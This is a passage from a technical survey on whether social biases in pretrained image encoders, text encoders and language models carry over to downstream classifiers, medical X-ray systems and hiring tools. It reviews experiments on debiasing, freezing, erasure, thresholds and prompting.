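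The approach sometimes failed. An encoder trained to predict occupations and then to work out whom pronouns refer to was more gender-biased than one trained only on the pronoun task, even when the first stage included bias mitigation. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points with a mitigated first stage, 10.5 with an unmitigated one, and 8.0 with no first stage. Treating several biases at once worked for some combinations of datasets but not others.

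Jin and colleagues offer an explanation for the cases where mitigation lasted. Their penalty reduced both the influence of group words on the prediction and the gradient of that influence, meaning how readily it changes as the weights change. Fine-tuning on the new task therefore had little tendency, at first, to restore the old bias.

Freezing the repaired encoder did not reliably preserve the benefit. It lowered bias further when the second task was Gab (from 12.2 to 7.8) but raised it when the second task was Stormfront (from 6.9 to 8.2). On tweets in African-American English, which the researchers assumed were harmless, freezing reduced the share that the filter did not flag from 81% to 65%. Jin and colleagues suspect that a frozen encoder gives the head less information, so the head relies on simple cues.

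Their success is compatible with the failures of SentDebias. Their mitigation changed how a classifier uses group words, on a labelled task similar to the later one, whereas SentDebias edits an association between words. But a provider can prepare an encoder this way only for uses that it can foresee and has labelled data for.

### Biases that the task data never touch

Experiments on images give a clearer idea of when fine-tuning leaves an old bias alone. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, begin with a linear classifier. For a training example $x$ with label $y$, the gradient of the loss is

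$$\nabla\ell=(\sigma(w\cdot x)-y)\,x$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Every update is a multiple of $x$. If one of the numbers in $x$ is 0 in every task example, training never changes the weight on it. Suppose the pretrained weights are (1, 5) and the second number is always 0 in the task data. Fine-tuning can turn the 1 into anything, but the 5 stays, and it will affect the first real input whose second number isn't 0.

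This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, because changing one weight can affect many features. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a network on the altered dataset, and adapted it to other image tasks. Adding the square to test images then caused more mistakes than it did in a network with no planted bias. The effect was strongest when they trained only the last layer on the new task. It was weaker when they trained the whole network, and weaker still in most of the other network designs they trained this way.

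They also tried to remove the planted bias by scattering yellow squares at random through the task images. This removed the bias when fine-tuning could change every layer, but only partly when it could change just the last layer.

To test whether a social bias survives fine-tuning, researchers trained a network to tell young faces from old ones using 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 old men. They then fine-tuned it on women only, half of them young and half old. The network still tended to classify men as old, whether or not the earlier layers were frozen. Adding men of both ages to the fine-tuning data didn't remove the bias from the version with frozen layers.

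A bias can also carry over into the fine-tuned model without anyone planting it. Networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, which has a category for chain-link fences, are sensitive to chain-like patterns. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, none of them fences. Even after full fine-tuning, laying a chain-like pattern over the test pictures pushed the network's predictions towards one category. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were unaffected.

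Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They pretrained one network to classify celebrities by gender, as an extreme case of a gendered encoder, and three others for comparison, to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They fine-tuned every layer on 1,024 images to detect each of 11 attributes, and compared false positive rates for women and men.

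The gendered network gave a larger gap than the most biased of the other three networks for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). The inherited bias tended to be worse for attributes that were more strongly correlated with gender in the task data, and for those that were harder to see than gender.

More task data removed the difference between the networks. About 512 images were enough for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. These thresholds are rough, since the gap for earrings was still larger at 1,024 images in the first comparison.

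The composition of the fine-tuning data also mattered. Wang and Russakovsky measured an attribute's correlation with gender as the percentage of images with that attribute that show women. Raising this percentage from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half and preserved the accuracy gained from pretraining. A developer could therefore choose the most accurate encoder and correct its bias with well-chosen fine-tuning data.

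Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. That explains part of it, but the bias against men and the chain-link bias both survived full fine-tuning. The task data also differed. Wang and Russakovsky's images showed both women and men, so training could correct the network's errors about each. The experiment that found bias against men used only women's faces, which couldn't directly teach the network anything about men.

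The total size of a fine-tuning dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much bias it will overwrite. A forum might train its filter on a hundred thousand labelled comments, of which only forty mention Sikhs. For that group, the filter is much closer to the model Steed and colleagues trained on data with every mention removed than to one trained on plentiful data.

### Language models that make decisions from tables

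Developers rarely retrain every weight of a large language model. They often freeze the model or use LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the frozen weights. Either way, training on the task data is less likely to overwrite what the model already contains.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested whether debiasing carries over under these conditions. They used versions of Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 with 2 to 8 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. Before adapting the models to any task, the researchers retrained them on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as possible answers. The training made the stereotypical answer less likely and the other more likely. It also penalized the squared difference between the two probabilities, to keep the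 bias from reversing. Another penalty kept each model's answers to neutral questions close to those it gave before retraining.

This worked well on held-out questions of the same kind. In Llama, the stereotypical answer's share of the two options' combined probability fell from 78% to 53%. The difference between the options shrank by 85% to 93% across the three models. The improvement was much smaller on CrowS-Pairs, which covers other stereotypes, with Phi's score falling from 0.631 to 0.600.

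The models then predicted employment, income and credit risk from personal records written out as text, with phrases like "sex is Male". The table shows the sum of the true positive and false positive rate gaps before and after debiasing. "Frozen" means that a simple head was trained on the model's embeddings.

| Model and method | Employment | Income | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, frozen | 0.268 → 0.258 | 0.312 → 0.291 | 0.171 → 0.152 |
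| Gemma, frozen | 0.264 → 0.248 | 0.291 → 0.288 | 0.094 → 0.141 |
| Phi, frozen | 0.287 → 0.261 | 0.292 → 0.287 | 0.097 → 0.082 |
| Llama, LoRA | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi, LoRA | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

The gap fell in 16 of 18 cases, but usually not by much. Averaged over employment and income, it fell about 6%, from 0.298 to 0.279, after the measured stereotype had fallen by around 90%. The credit results vary widely in both directions, probably because that dataset has only 1,000 records.

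With LoRA, eight of the nine combinations improved. Arzaghi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.019 for this result, from a test that counts improvements without measuring their size. The test also treats the nine results as independent, though they share three models and three datasets.

The experiment also lacks a control in which the models are retrained on unrelated questions, which would show whether the gaps would have fallen anyway. Jin and colleagues had shown that extra training can reduce bias without any mitigation. The setting also favoured transfer, because the records explicitly stated each person's sex and the researchers had added debiasing questions about income and employment to match the later tasks.

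Steed and colleagues retrained every weight on large datasets and found that debiasing the encoder hardly mattered. Arzaghi and colleagues froze most weights and aimed the debiasing at the task, and under those conditions it seems to matter a little. Their study doesn't overturn the older result, and they say they have not established a direct relationship between intrinsic bias and downstream fairness.

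Their most interesting result came when they also changed the task data, adding a copy of each record with the sex reversed and the outcome unchanged. For frozen Llama predicting employment, debiasing the model alone reduced the combined gap from 0.268 to 0.258, and adding the records alone reduced it to 0.262. Doing both reduced it to 0.167. Gemma and Phi showed the same pattern, as one would expect if the model and the task data can each cause the bias on their own. Steed and colleagues had recommended working on both stages when they presented their study in 2022. But on the income data, the combination helped Llama and Phi only slightly and made frozen Gemma worse.

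## Frozen encoders in chest radiography and hiring

Conditions for an upstream audit are best when the encoder is frozen, because every head receives the same embeddings and later training can't change what the auditor measured. Some customers have no way to change the encoder. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) examined an encoder that its provider had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States and offered only through an interface that takes in an image and returns its embedding.

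Each hospital still trains its own head on its own data and chooses the threshold above which a score counts as disease. Chest radiography is a good field for testing how much these choices matter, because several large public X-ray datasets include patients' sex and age, and two also include race.

### What an X-ray encoder represents and what a head uses

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that linear probes on a frozen model predicted patients' sex, age and race from chest X-rays more accurately than radiologists did. The comparison used 480 X-rays and three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience.

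In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) measured how well frozen encoders represent patients' groups and how unequally heads treat those groups. The encoders included RAD-DINO, trained on chest X-rays, and BiomedCLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on scientific images and their captions. They trained heads on X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, and measured underdiagnosis, how often a system labels an X-ray that shows disease as "no finding".

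A linear probe predicted sex from RAD-DINO's embeddings with an AUROC of 1.00, but the system underdiagnosed women and men at nearly the same rate. The probe predicted age less well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but the system missed disease 13.6 percentage points more often in patients under 40 than in those aged 60 to 80. With BiomedCLIP, the AUROC for age was lower (0.78) and the age gap in missed disease was larger (16.7 points). An auditor relying on probe scores alone would have investigated sex first and judged BiomedCLIP safer for young patients.

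One explanation is that a head uses an attribute only if that attribute helps predict the disease. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston. For each of 24 attributes, including sex, race and 20 diagnosed illnesses, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the embedding from the attribute. They subtracted the prediction from the embedding, retrained a linear head on what remained, and recorded how far its AUROC fell. They did this for ten findings and six encoders.

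| Attribute | How well a probe reads it (AUROC) | Average fall in the head's AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The best predictor of the fall was the odds ratio between the attribute and the finding. For example, if 60 of 100 patients with heart failure have fluid around the lungs, compared with 30 of 100 other patients, the odds are 60 to 40 and 30 to 70, so the odds ratio is 3.5. The absolute value of the odds ratio's logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in the fall across all 1,440 combinations. Adding the choice of encoder explained no more of the variation, though six encoders are too few to rule out a small effect.

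Part of this result is nearly arithmetic, since an attribute that has no association with a finding adds little to a linear head's accuracy, and removing it can't reduce that accuracy much. The result is still useful to an auditor, because the odds ratio comes from a hospital's own records and the encoder's provider can't calculate it. Kim and colleagues suggest that auditors use local odds ratios to decide which attributes to check first. But they could test the relationship at only one hospital, because no other public collection links chest X-rays to patients' other diagnoses.

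### Erasing age, sex and race

Askari and Golnari tested whether the demographic information contributes to the gaps. They used LEACE to make the groups' average embeddings equal for sex, race and age together, then retrained the heads, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the underdiagnosis gaps on CheXpert in percentage points.

| Comparison | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
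|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, against 60 to 80 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60, against 60 to 80 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black patients, against White | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The age gaps narrowed on both encoders, while the heads' AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. This is direct evidence that changing a shared representation can change a downstream error gap when the encoder stays frozen. The gaps shrank less on RAD-DINO, perhaps because erasure left more age information there that the nonlinear heads could use. After erasure, a nonlinear probe could still predict age moderately well from RAD-DINO (0.69) but barely from BiomedCLIP (0.56).

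Erasure did not help every group. With BiomedCLIP, the system's rate of missed disease was 2.7 points lower in patients over 80 than in those aged 60 to 80 before erasure, and 3.5 points higher afterwards.

This reversal could occur because disease is more common in some age groups than in others. Suppose a head gives every healthy patient a "no finding" score of 1 and every sick patient a score of 0. If 30% of patients aged 60 to 80 are healthy and 10% of those over 80 are, the groups' average scores are 0.3 and 0.1. Equalizing the averages raises the score of every patient over 80 by 0.2 relative to the younger group, which moves sick patients' scores closer to the threshold for "no finding". Patients under 40 are more often healthy, so equalizing lowers their scores and the system misses less of their disease.

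The evidence comes from three runs on one dataset. On BiomedCLIP, the under-40 gap fell by 11.3 points, with a confidence interval of 7.3 to 15.3, but an interval based on three runs is crude. The interval for the change in BiomedCLIP's gap between Black and White patients includes zero. In a second dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the gaps followed a different pattern and were mostly smaller. Askari and Golnari did not test erasure on that dataset. RAD-DINO's training data also included CheXpert, so its results may not carry over to a hospital whose X-rays were not in its training data.

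Kim and colleagues got a different result when they removed age, heart failure and another heart condition together from the embeddings. The heads' AUROC fell by 0.026, but the differences in AUROC between age groups and between the sexes did not narrow. The other study measured underdiagnosis, which, unlike AUROC, depends on where a hospital sets its threshold.

### One threshold, unequal errors

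Suppose a head scores ten X-rays from each of two groups and gives each patient in group B ten points more than the matching patient in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores without the disease | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |
| Scores with the disease | 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| False positive rate, threshold 48 | 20% | 40% |
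| True positive rate, threshold 48 | 80% | 100% |

The head ranks patients equally well in both groups, with 24 of the 25 pairs in the right order in each. At a shared threshold of 48, it gives twice as many false alarms in group B as in group A and misses a case only in group A. Raising group B's threshold to 58 would make both error rates equal across the groups without changing the encoder or the head.

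Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found a similar pattern across nine public encoders. They trained a linear head for each of 13 findings on each encoder, which gave 117 systems, and set each system's threshold to catch 80% of positive cases in the validation data. They then compared race groups within each of the two hospitals that record race.

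| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a significant race gap in false positives | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positives, in percentage points | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| Gap in false positives expected by chance | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Systems with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Median gap in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Gap in AUROC expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |

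Chance alone can produce a gap, because these figures compare the highest group with the lowest and finite samples rarely give the same rate. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated this chance gap by repeatedly resampling patients together with all their X-rays. Keeping each patient's X-rays together matters because, when they shuffled the race labels so that any gap was due to chance, a test that treated every X-ray as independent still found a "significant" gap in false positive rates about half the time.

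The gap in false positives hardly depended on the encoder. When each hospital was tested separately and the results were averaged, the median gap was 9.2 points for the public encoders and 9.6 points for encoders that Lotfinia and colleagues had pretrained on equal numbers of X-rays from each race category. It was 9.3 points for an encoder with random weights, and all 13 systems that used that encoder had a significant gap. The gap can therefore arise without bias from pretraining, through the patients, their X-rays, the labels or the training of the head. An upstream audit that looked for the cause in the encoder's training data would probably have found nothing to fix.

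Differences in patients' age and X-ray angle explained only some of the gap, since 88 of the 117 systems still had a significant gap when the researchers held both constant. The researchers did not establish what caused the rest.

A group with a lower false positive rate can also have more of its findings missed. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical system wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic or Latino patients' X-rays and 28% of White patients', and caught only 50% of the Hispanic or Latino patients' findings, compared with 70% of the White patients'. In this hospital, one race group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest true positive rate in 60 of the 117 systems, when about 29 would be expected by chance. A shift in scores would produce this pattern. The pattern was much weaker in CheXpert (48 systems, against 39 expected), and no race gap in true positive rates was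 significant in either hospital, perhaps because far fewer X-rays show a given disease than don't.

The evidence that the systems rank patients equally well within every race is also weaker than it looks from the zeros in the table. In MIMIC-CXR, a gap in AUROC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, even before correction for multiple tests, so the study could easily have missed a gap of 0.05.

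Chance may also explain much of the gap in an earlier study. Kim and colleagues reported an average AUROC gap of 0.069 between race groups, at least 30 times the loss from removing race, and concluded that use of race does not explain the gap. But Lotfinia and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a gap of 0.046 among four race groups in the same hospital. The two studies defined their groups and labels differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

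Age differs from race in that, within hospitals, 64 of the 117 systems had a significant gap in AUROC between age groups, so adjusting thresholds would not be enough. For race, Lotfinia and colleagues advise hospitals to examine the threshold before they retrain anything, though they did not test new thresholds themselves. Setting a separate threshold for each race would require the hospital to know a patient's race and use it in the diagnosis. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a less intrusive approach by Lotter, who reduced a race gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from different angles.

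Auditors should also test each hospital separately. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the patients, 40 of the 117 systems appeared to have a race gap in AUROC, but none had a gap within either hospital. All the Hispanic or Latino patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients from CheXpert, so the pooled comparison between races was partly a comparison between hospitals. An upstream auditor with a large mixed dataset could easily mistake a difference between hospitals for a race gap.

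### Scoring applicants

Some recruiters train a head on a frozen text encoder to score applicants, and others use the encoder to rank applicants by how close their profiles are to a job description.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) studied the first kind of system with nine encoders, from GloVe and BERT to two that OpenAI sells. They used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a short biography and two suitability scores, one fair and one deliberately biased by gender. They trained the heads on the biased scores, as a firm with a prejudiced hiring record would unknowingly do, and used the fair scores to check the results.

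A small neural network given the embedding from any of the nine encoders, along with some structured facts from the CV, identified gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy. Removing names, pronouns and titles from the biographies lowered accuracy to between 74.5% and 80.2%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

The hundred best applicants by the fair scores were 49 men and 51 women. With BERT embeddings of the original biographies, the head's top hundred included 45 of those men but only 20 of the women. With the scrubbed biographies, it included 40 of the men and 34 of the women. The other encoders followed the same pattern. The gap between the share of these men and the share of these women who made the head's top hundred was 49 to 63 percentage points before scrubbing and 9 to 21 after. Training the network to hide gender also helped on the original biographies, but scrubbing the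 text helped more for almost every encoder.

The heads learned to discriminate because they were trained on biased scores and the embeddings contained information about gender. A probe can detect that information, so a provider could correctly warn every customer that heads trained on these embeddings can learn to discriminate by gender.

However, the probe scores did not help to choose between encoders. Across the nine encoders, the rank correlation between gender accuracy and the gap in applicants found is about −0.3, both before and after scrubbing. With so few encoders, that is indistinguishable from zero. After scrubbing, the probe predicted gender most accurately from OpenAI's larger encoder, but that encoder's gap of 15 points was in the middle of the range. The comparison is rough, because each system had its own balance between accuracy and fairness, and finding one more woman changes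 the gap by two points. Real CVs also contain more varied clues to gender than synthetic ones.

### When a supplier fine-tunes the encoder first

The frozen encoder that firms use may differ from the one its original provider released. For example, a recruitment software company can fine-tune a public encoder once and then supply it to all its clients. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning E5, a family of open multilingual encoders. One trains the encoder to tell relevant pairs of documents from irrelevant ones. The other, distillation, trains it to imitate another model's outputs.

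The study calculated the average cosine similarity between real biographies of men and women within each of 28 professions. A lower average supposedly means more gender bias. Distillation lowered the average from 0.776 to 0.599, and it fell in every profession. Training on relevant and irrelevant pairs made no significant difference.

This measure has no baseline. Distillation could push all biographies further apart, regardless of gender. The similarity between men's and women's biographies would then fall, but so would the similarity among men's biographies. Yadav found signs of this problem. After subtracting the average embedding from every biography's embedding, or removing the directions in which the embeddings varied most, the difference between the distilled and original encoders became unstable and sometimes reversed.

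A second test, on StereoSet's sentences, provides better evidence. Both distilled encoders placed stereotypical statements about professions closer to their context than anti-stereotypical ones, while the original encoder showed no significant preference. The differences were small, at 0.013 and 0.007 in cosine, and came from 24 tests with no correction for multiple comparisons. On race, the smaller distilled encoder showed no preference for stereotypes, while the original did. Yadav did not measure whether any of this changed the ranking of applicants. The study gives a good reason to audit the version of the encoder that clients receive, but its evidence against distillation is weak.

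### Ranking applicants by similarity

Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested eleven encoders by ranking applicants by similarity, without a head. They generated 4,019 artificial profiles in five languages, based on records from Malt, the freelancer marketplace where they work. For 669 of these profiles, they made a twin that differed only in grammatical gender. In French, for example, *un consultant expérimenté* became *une consultante expérimentée*. They then ranked both versions against 200 project descriptions, leaving the other profiles unchanged.

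The main measure is the share of cases in which both versions reached the top ten, out of those in which at least one did. The table shows five of the encoders and a standard score for the quality of each one's top ten, where 1 is the best possible.

| Encoder | Quality of ranking | Both versions in top ten, French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (small) | 0.46 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| E5 (base) | 0.47 | 20% | 41% | 25% |
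| BGE-m3 | 0.53 | 59% | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.65 | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.72 | 74% | 53% | 73% |

With the smallest E5 encoder, whenever the masculine or feminine version of a French profile reached the top ten, the other version did not. With the base version of E5, nearly all the changes in rank between French versions favoured the masculine one. With Arctic Embed, the changes favoured masculine and feminine profiles about equally. This is fairer to women as a group, but an individual's chances still depend on whether a noun has a masculine or feminine ending. Arctic Embed also ranked candidates best, so a firm could have avoided E5's bias without accepting worse rankings.

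The ranking depends only on similarity, as in Bolukbasi and colleagues' imaginary university directory, so a provider could run this test once on behalf of all the firms that use the encoder unaltered. The provider would have to test every language its customers use, though. All eleven encoders scored 100% in English and Dutch, so a provider that tested only in English would have approved E5 for use in France.

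The perfect English scores show very little about fairness to women, because the English twins differed only by a few pronouns and the profiles contained no names. An earlier study by Wilson and Caliskan, cited by Jouanneau and colleagues, added names associated with race and gender to English résumés and found significant disparities in which résumés the encoders retrieved.

### A fair subspace learned on one task

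Each firm or hospital has to scrub text and adjust thresholds itself. A provider would prefer to repair the representation once and have the repair work on unseen tasks. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) tried this on photographs of celebrities, using DINOv2, a general image encoder, and two versions of CLIP. They kept each encoder frozen and trained a small network on top of it to produce a new embedding of 256 numbers, which training sorted into two parts. The prediction head receives only the "fair space", which should depend as little as possible on gender. The "sensitive space" collects the information about gender.

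The researchers trained this split to predict whether a person has high cheekbones. They then froze it and trained a new linear head on the fair space alone, without gender labels, to predict whether a person is young. For comparison, they did the same with a network trained to predict high cheekbones without regard to fairness. The table shows the results for predicting youth, first with the ordinary network and then with the fair space. Gaps are in percentage points, and average precision measures how well the head ranks young people above others.

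| Frozen encoder | Gap in share predicted young | Sum of true and false positive rate gaps | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 21.4 → 9.1 | 23.6 → 4.8 | 96.5 → 93.1 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 23.4 → 12.2 | 29.4 → 8.5 | 96.6 → 93.6 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | 23.5 → 9.1 | 35.3 → 7.1 | 95.2 → 90.9 |

Theory gives some reason to expect the first column. Shkabrii and colleagues proved that for any linear head on the fair space, the gap between the groups' average raw scores is at most

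$$c\,B\sqrt{K d}\,\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the fair space, $K$ is the number of outputs, $B$ is the head's largest weight, and $c$ depends on the sizes of the groups. HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) is the sum of the squared covariances between each dimension of the fair space and membership of each group. It is zero when the groups have the same average embedding, which is the condition LEACE also enforces. HSIC doesn't depend on what the head predicts, so a fair space with low HSIC limits the gap on any task, provided the people are similar and the head's weights aren't too large.

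The bound doesn't cover error rates or accuracy, so the other two columns are more informative. Both results were good on all three encoders, so they are unlikely to depend on a quirk of one encoder.

They are still a narrow basis for a general claim. The researchers tested one pair of tasks in one direction, with the same collection of faces and sensitive attribute. Cheekbones and youth are both visible in the shape of a face, so a network trained to recognise cheekbones could easily keep the information needed to recognise youth. It might discard what a less related task needs, such as recognising a hat. The theorems of Lechner and colleagues also rule out any guarantee of parity once the population changes, and this experiment kept the population the same.

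The repair also depends on customers using linear heads. A nonlinear probe could still identify gender with 97.2% balanced accuracy from the fair space learned on cheekbones with CLIP ViT-L/14. In other experiments, Shkabrii and colleagues found that much of the benefit remained when they trained a nonlinear head together with the fair space. They did not test training a nonlinear head later on a finished fair space, as the recruitment firm might do. A stronger test for hiring would learn the fair space from one employer's applicants for one job, then apply it to a different job at another employer.

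## Language models adapted by prompting and preference training

Many firms that build on a large language model only prompt it, which leaves its weights unchanged. For example, a recruitment firm might send the model a job description and a résumé and ask for a score. The firm adds no task-specific head and no training data of its own that could override what the model has learned.

Pretraining on general text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The developer then usually trains this model further, once for all customers, on instructions paired with good answers (instruction training, also called supervised fine-tuning) and on pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked (preference training). Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Most customers receive the resulting chat model. An auditor could therefore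 examine either of two shared models, the base model or the chat model. Their biases might differ, because the further training might remove a bias or introduce a new one.

### One measure for both sides

Earlier comparisons used different measures upstream and downstream, which could by itself have lowered the correlations. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, avoided this problem by using the same measure twice. They took 3,160 WinoBias sentences, each with a pronoun and two occupations it might refer to. For each occupation $o$, they calculated a selection bias:

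$$b_o=\Pr(\text{model picks } o\mid\text{male pronoun})-\Pr(\text{model picks } o\mid\text{female pronoun})$$

If a model picks "mechanic" 80% of the time when the pronoun is "he" and 30% when it is "she", the selection bias for mechanics is 50 percentage points. The upstream version of the test let the model continue plain text, while the downstream version put the same sentence into a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples.

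The researchers correlated the two sets of scores across 40 occupations in four instruction-trained models (Falcon, Mistral and two sizes of Llama 3). Every correlation was at least 0.94. The correlations stayed at 0.92 or higher when prompts asked for gender equality or for answers that "embrace misogyny". Llama 3 8B's average bias also changed little, from 27.8% with a neutral question to 25.8% with the equality prompts and 32.8% with the misogyny prompts.

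*Bias after Prompting*, a 2025 follow-up by the same group, found correlations of at least 0.90 with up to 100 worked examples, and 0.98 when Llama 3 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering. The group also tested the base versions of Mistral and Falcon, because all the other results came from instruction-trained models. The base models' upstream and downstream scores correlated at 0.96 to 0.98. The upstream scores of the base and instruction-trained versions correlated at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

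### What the high correlations leave open

Prompting involves no task data, so shared stereotypes in two training sets can't explain these correlations. But using the same sentences and the same 40 occupations for the upstream and downstream measurements can still raise them. All four models' leanings largely followed American employment statistics, and any two models that have learned that most mechanics are men and most nurses are women will produce similar lists of scores. Llama's upstream scores might therefore predict Falcon's downstream scores almost as well as they predict Llama's own. Correlating scores between different models would show how much of the 0.94 is specific to each model.

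The results for other groups are harder to interpret. The correlation for age was at least 0.98, but it came from only two categories, old and not old, with five runs of each. If two categories differ consistently on both measures, the correlation will be close to 1 or −1 regardless of the size of the differences. Without debiasing, the correlations were as low as 0.42 for nationality, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.69 for religion.

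A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a bias. The table gives the average absolute selection bias in each setting, followed in brackets by its correlation with the plain-text scores. The last two columns show two of the prompts the group tried as remedies.

| Model | Plain text | Multiple-choice question | Neutral placeholders first | Reversed stereotypes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 27.8% (0.98) | 5.7% (0.69) | 18.1% (−0.62) |
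| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 9.9% (0.94) | 6.0% (0.88) | 29.0% (−0.80) |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 28.2% (0.97) | 18.0% (0.93) | 15.5% (0.87) |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 27.8% (0.98) | 16.4% (0.95) | 15.9% (−0.56) |

(The paper prints identical multiple-choice results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral in all eight columns of one table, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.)

Putting the sentences into a question more than halved the bias of Llama 3 70B, although the correlation was still 0.94. In Llama 3 8B, the improvement came entirely from sentences whose grammar determines the answer, where bias fell from 27.7% to 7.3%. Bias rose slightly, from 46.0% to 48.7%, in sentences whose grammar leaves the answer open. The plain-text scores may also be unreliable for choosing a model. Falcon had the second-lowest bias on plain text and the highest when it answered questions, though four models are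 too few to establish a pattern. As with RPAM, the evidence is about how items rank within a model.

### Debiasing by prompt

*Bias after Prompting* concludes that no debiasing prompt reliably prevents transfer, because none broke the correlation in every model. Even so, one method reduced average bias in all four models, by between 36% and 80%. In this method, the model is given the question first with neutral placeholders and then with the original words. But the method also sharply lowered Falcon's accuracy on unambiguous sentences, from 92.8% to 77.1%.

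The other method in the table begins the prompt with reversed stereotypes, such as a statement that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. In Llama 3 70B, this turned the correlation negative, which counts as a success if the aim is to break the correlation. But it also tripled the bias, with the model now favouring the opposite stereotypes.

Plain instructions had much less effect. A request to avoid stereotypes slightly reduced bias in Llama 3 8B and slightly increased it in Llama 3 70B and Falcon. Two methods that prompted Llama 3 8B to reconsider its answers slightly increased its bias. A firm that adds such an instruction to its prompt should therefore measure the effect on its own model's bias.

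### From the training text to the chat model

Unlike Llama's developers, the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, along with the base model and later versions. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used these releases to trace occupational gender bias from the training text to the chat model. The researchers sampled documents from Dolma, OLMo 7B's training data, and counted gendered words in sentences that mentioned any of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had the models generate over three million texts about people in these occupations.

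The table shows how far the gender balance was from even. If 13% of the gendered words for an occupation are female, its score is 0.37, the distance between 0.13 and 0.5. The score would also be 0.37 if 87% were female.

| Occupations | Dolma text | Base model | After instruction training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
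| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All 220 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model exaggerated the imbalance in its training text, mostly by mentioning too few women. The final chat model had the same overall score as the text, but it over-represented women in most occupations. An auditor of the base model would have correctly flagged construction, but would have passed healthcare support, where the final model was most unbalanced. Traditionally male jobs still had relatively fewer women than other jobs in the final model.

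Part of the change may come from the difference in prompts. Thaler and colleagues prompted the base model with unfinished sentences and the trained versions with questions, because a base model does not answer questions coherently.

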